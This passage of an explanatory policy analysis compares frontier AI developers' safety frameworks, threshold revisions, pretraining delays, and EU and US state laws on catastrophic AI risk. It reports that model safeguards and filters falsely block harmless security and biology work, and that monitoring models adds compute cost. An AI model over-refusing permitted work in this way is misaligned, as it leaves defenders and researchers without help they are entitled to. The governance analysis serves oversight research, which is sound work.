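The estimates are broadly consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both use the AI Futures Project's modelling. Gould and Bostock plausibly attribute the small gain in time from the waits to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures comes close to gaining that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day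 wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

The delay still has some value, even though it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. It is meant to ensure that one particular model does not exist before its protections do, and for that model Anthropic's security staff gain the full six weeks. In the earlier inequality, the delay adds almost nothing to the time left, G / v, but the work done during it can shorten the remaining lead time, L. If the protections need another nine months, six weeks is still far too little.

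Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic could answer by letting its outside evaluators check its earlier schedule. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, or pause the research while governments negotiate, because either would slow the work that continues during a pretraining delay.

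### The cost of false alarms

A developer that acts at a probability of one in 21 should expect 20 of every 21 alarms to be false. If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, those 20 false alarms together do exactly as much harm as one missed crossing. The rule therefore requires the developer to keep responding even after a long run of false alarms, which anyone would find hard.

Some of the downsides of safeguards are now measurable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. In September, paddo (2026) reported in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The models have identical weights, and Fable scored lower because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

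Filters produce false alarms on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model answers when Fable's safeguards detect a risky topic. This happens in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes affects harmless requests. Suppose the rate is 5% and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the filter catches every malicious session, only one in 500 interrupted sessions is malicious. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

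A false alarm gives most users a slightly worse answer, which matters little. It matters more for people who defend computer systems or develop vaccines, because their questions look most like an attacker's. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate security work. If defenders take longer to repair flaws as a result, false alarms cause some of the harm that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Vetted access reduces this problem if the vetting is quick.

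Pausing is expensive, but a company can resume work when better evidence arrives, whereas nobody can undo a release of model weights or a pandemic. A developer can therefore justify a short pause on weaker evidence than a long one, particularly if it uses the time to run a test that would settle the question. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. If companies published in advance which results would start and end a pause, their staff and customers could plan for false alarms, and outsiders could see when a company had ignored a real warning.

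## What company policies and laws require, and what they leave out

The leading developers' frameworks cover in some detail how far models are from a threshold, but they contain little about the speed of progress and set no lead time. American state legislators have mostly required companies to publish a framework and follow it, without specifying its contents. Anything a company leaves out of its framework is therefore usually missing from its legal duties too.

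### The same six questions for each framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Google published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) in April. OpenAI (2026) still treats its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, but in May it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European law.

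The table compares these with two general standards. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU Code | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
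| How to judge nearness | An overall argument from tests and other evidence | Tests with preset score levels, then expert judgement | Tests with an alert threshold below each critical level | Risk tiers that each company defines | No method |
| Forecast required | No date, but an expected doubling of progress counts as a crossing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lead time | None | None | A "safety buffer" of unstated length | None | None |
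| Deciding tests named in advance | No | Score levels set but not listed | Alert thresholds set but not listed | Left to each company | No |
| Outside review required | Only in some cases | No | No | Usually | No |
| What follows a crossing | Planned protections, and a delay only in some competitive situations | No release until safeguards make the risk acceptable | A response plan, and no general release until the risk is acceptable | More protections, then a new assessment | Stop if the risk is unacceptable |

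Google has the clearest procedure for a model approaching a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how far it is from the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of protections, but if Google thinks the model is still far from that level, it may just move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too low. However, Google's framework doesn't list the alert thresholds, so outsiders wouldn't know if Google moved one. Google also sets these thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels and may wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing specific protections. If those protections took nine months to build, the alert would probably come too late.

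Anthropic is the most open about what it cannot do, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a strong overall argument that their systems are safe, but concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

This flexibility can reduce false alarms. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 10% chance of an alarming result even when the model is harmless. If a single alarming result counted as crossing the threshold, a harmless model would be flagged 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But a developer that chooses how to weigh the results after seeing them can explain away every alarming one. Requiring at least three alarming results would cut the false-alarm rate to 7% and still commit the developer to a rule in advance.

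### When outsiders get to check

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, decide whether a report is that heavily redacted. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. The terms of these reviews are good. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see everything except what the law prevents the company from sharing, and they can publish their disagreements.

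The first condition may not have applied yet. The rule on reviews covers a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its November declaration that it had met the threshold on expected future models. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February. Anthropic could settle the question there by treating the declaration as enough for the condition to apply.

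Under their own policies, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input, and Google involves them where it considers this appropriate. Both have used outside testers, but either could stop without breaking its policy. It is not yet clear who would qualify as an external evaluator in Europe, where the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still seeking advice in June 2026 on how independent and how qualified such evaluators should be.

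### What a crossing obliges a company to do

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that once models can automate AI research, developers make a strong argument that even the best-resourced governments could not steal or misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, closely monitor all its AI development, improve its alignment tests and publish reports, but it does not promise that these measures will be enough.

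Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations:

- It has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker.

Neither condition is likely to be met. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote in November, so a clear lead would be unusual. The second commitment does not apply if even one serious competitor has weak protections. Most likely, several companies will be close together and at least one will have weak protections. The policy would then require no delay, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

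Google also takes competitors into account. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, it may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. Each company can be right about this while the total risk grows. If one unprotected model creates a 5% annual chance of a disaster and each further one adds half a percentage point, five companies releasing one each create a 7% chance, although four of them can truthfully call their contribution small. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), EU officials told companies in July that they should use clauses like Google's only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

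A company's safety policy requires no response to a danger it does not cover. In April 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had comparable results on the same simulated cyberattack. The results led OpenAI to add safeguards under its framework, but Anthropic's policy required no response. Three months later, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks, though it had thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, so it may have duties on cyber risk that the policy does not mention.

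### Europe's forecasting duty

The EU Code of Practice contains the most explicit forecasting duty in any of these documents. Under Measure 1.1 of the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must define tiers for each risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

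Suppose a company's best model is in the second tier for biological weapons. The company estimates a 20% chance of having a third-tier model within six months, 50% within a year and 80% within two years. If third-tier protections take nine months, the chance that the model arrives first is about 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%. The company should already have started work on the protections. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could also check the forecast against what happened and give less weight to forecasts from companies that are repeatedly wrong.

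The duty has three weaknesses. First, a company could answer "between six months and four years", which is hard to prove wrong and too wide to help with planning.

Second, the company defines the tiers that the estimate depends on, and a model can reach the top one. OpenAI said in September that Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold, which is worded almost exactly like the highest of its three cyber tiers. Unless OpenAI adds a fourth tier, it has nothing left to forecast for cyberattacks, the area where its models are most advanced.

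Third, each company forecasts only its own models, whereas the public needs to know when *anyone* will cross. Suppose four companies put their chances of reaching a dangerous tier within a year at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If their progress is independent, the chance that at least one gets there is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 70%

If they all depend on the same advances, so that the slower companies succeed only when the fastest does, the chance is 40%. Nobody can tell from the separate estimates which case is closer to the truth, so the Code allows companies to use forecasts they produce together. The Commission discussed such pooled forecasts in March 2026, but they do not appear in CADE's summary of the signatories' July meeting, and none seems to have been published since.

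Companies have also published very few estimates of when their models will reach higher risk tiers. The OpenAI and Google frameworks contain no estimated dates, and neither does the one xAI (2026) published in June. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, so the AI Office may have unpublished estimates. The companies had an example to follow, since METR (2025) had released a sample framework in August 2025 with a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

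xAI's document would make a forecast hard to interpret anyway. The company says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not define any. The whole sentence also appears in OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, which does define them.

It is also unclear who would use the estimates. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of this chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. They recommended a unit to do this and at least 100 staff for AI safety.

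The duty also applies only to companies that sign. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a February 2026 newsletter, the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed at all. Meta must still comply with the AI Act but can do so another way. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Since August it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

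### American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the law does not prescribe thresholds or tests, or require a forecast. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

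This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that writes "we will test every four months" breaks a clear promise if it tests after five, but it could hardly break a promise that "we may test more often where appropriate". Publishing a policy still has some value, because staff, journalists and competitors can compare it with what the company does.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Incident reports cover events that have already happened, so they can improve estimates of harm but don't directly warn that a threshold is near.

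Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but has much less to check if the company never said which results would matter.

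### Bills that would act on speed or on precursors

Members of the US Congress have proposed going much further, though none of the bills has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

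A speed limit addresses the trajectory directly, which none of the company frameworks does. The regulator also wouldn't need to know where the threshold is, because slower progress leaves more time before reaching it. But the regulator would need a measure of speed that companies could not easily dispute. Claude Mythos Preview's gain is 44 points a year compared with one earlier Anthropic model and 54 compared with another, so whether it broke a limit of 50 would depend on the comparison. Companies could also slow their releases while continuing to build stronger models for internal use, unless the limit covered those too.

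Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, it would gain 21 points in that time, or 42 at double that rate.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that this would make existing systems illegal. Banning precursors allows the law to apply before a dangerous system exists, but a system can have a trait necessary for superintelligence and still be far from it. The choice of traits therefore determines whether the law prevents a catastrophe or mainly stops useful products. If today's systems already have the listed traits, finding them in a new system would also give no warning of new danger.

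### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Since state laws largely hold companies to their own policies, it matters how easily a company can rewrite them. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. It publishes every version with a list of changes, so its revisions are much easier to follow than most other companies'.

The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general argument that a model was far enough below a threshold, because it said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also admitted some lapses under the old rules (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's answers, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin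 the policy required.

The same revision downgraded an early threshold. Anthropic had originally required stronger protections for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. After the revision, it required only more testing and faster preparation for such a model, having concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first set, did not justify the stronger protections. But the revision also added a threshold for AI research.

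In March 2025 Anthropic divided the research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

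Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

The wording of the remaining research threshold also changed. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified the pace. It called this a clarification, but the two readings are far apart. In the simple model discussed earlier, where algorithms account for half of progress and research depends equally on labour and computing power, doubling productivity multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by √2. Overall progress then rises by a factor of

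(1 + 1.41) / 2 ≈ 1.2

A model would cross the threshold when progress was either 20% or 100% faster than normal, depending on the reading. The July revision again made the threshold harder to cross by excluding cases in which AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

Anthropic's later revisions to the research threshold made it harder to cross, and the company made them when it could see which way its own results were heading. That invites suspicion, but there is also an innocent explanation for the changes. People find the flaws in a rule when they first have to apply it, which happens when models get close to the threshold. Anthropic gave a reason for most of the changes, and in November it declared the reworded threshold met, which a company trying to avoid that result would not have done. To ease the suspicion, it could apply both the old and new wording in one more round of tests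 and publish both verdicts.

Other companies have also changed thresholds at convenient moments. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left them out.

### Whether hard commitments were worth keeping

Changes to what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold matter more than changes to the threshold's wording. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 turned the equivalent standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that stopping alone makes the world less safe,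 and that careful developers who stopped would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the company's move away from "hard commitments", which he expected to upset some people. He thought the old policy had never been as binding as it seemed, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

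He is right about the text, but a promise that a company can withdraw still has some force. The company has to withdraw it publicly and explain why, and until then its staff can cite the promise when they want to stop a project. The new policy also changes the default. Anthropic previously would have needed to justify continuing without adequate protections, but now, in most situations, somebody has to persuade it to stop.

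The timing also weakens Anthropic's case. Anthropic fears having to stop while less careful rivals continue, but it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the commitment until then. But dropping the commitment just as it became burdensome would have lost Anthropic far more trust than giving notice.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It values the new risk reports and the published roadmap of safety goals, but notes that both depend largely on Anthropic reporting on itself. It is most concerned that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

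The new reports have already proved useful. METR could challenge the public wording of the August report only because it had read the private version. But greater openness only lets people learn that a company has crossed a threshold, and someone still needs the power to make the company act.

### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on every criterion, with lower marks for phrases like "may consider" than for firm commitments. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, so Anthropic's total is

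(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

The table shows six of the companies, ordered by their scores for analysing risks and setting thresholds. The last row combines the highest mark that any company received on each criterion.

| Company | Analysing risks and setting thresholds | Governance | Protections | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 33% |
| Meta | 27% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
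| Anthropic | 21% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 21% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 18% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 24% |
| Median of all 12 | 17% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 39% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 54% |

The column on analysis and thresholds is the most relevant to judging how close AI development is to a catastrophic-risk threshold. A company that copied the best practices of all its competitors would score only 39% in this column, the lowest of any, compared with 75% on governance. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Companies could therefore fix much of their governance by copying each other, but they would have to develop new practices for thresholds.

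The scores have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues point out. They rated only the text of each company's framework, so their method would miss xAI's release of Grok 4 without the published test results its framework had promised. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third overall. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2, so it does not reflect the change from commitments to recommendations.

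Small differences between companies' total scores mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score on one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its total. Three such increases would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

Ratings also depend on what the raters include. Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind here because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail. But AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

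The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is more recent and also covers what companies do in practice. Anthropic again received the highest grade and led in five of six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers in more varied ways. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Mistral came last, although it had signed the EU Code and so accepted the duty to forecast.
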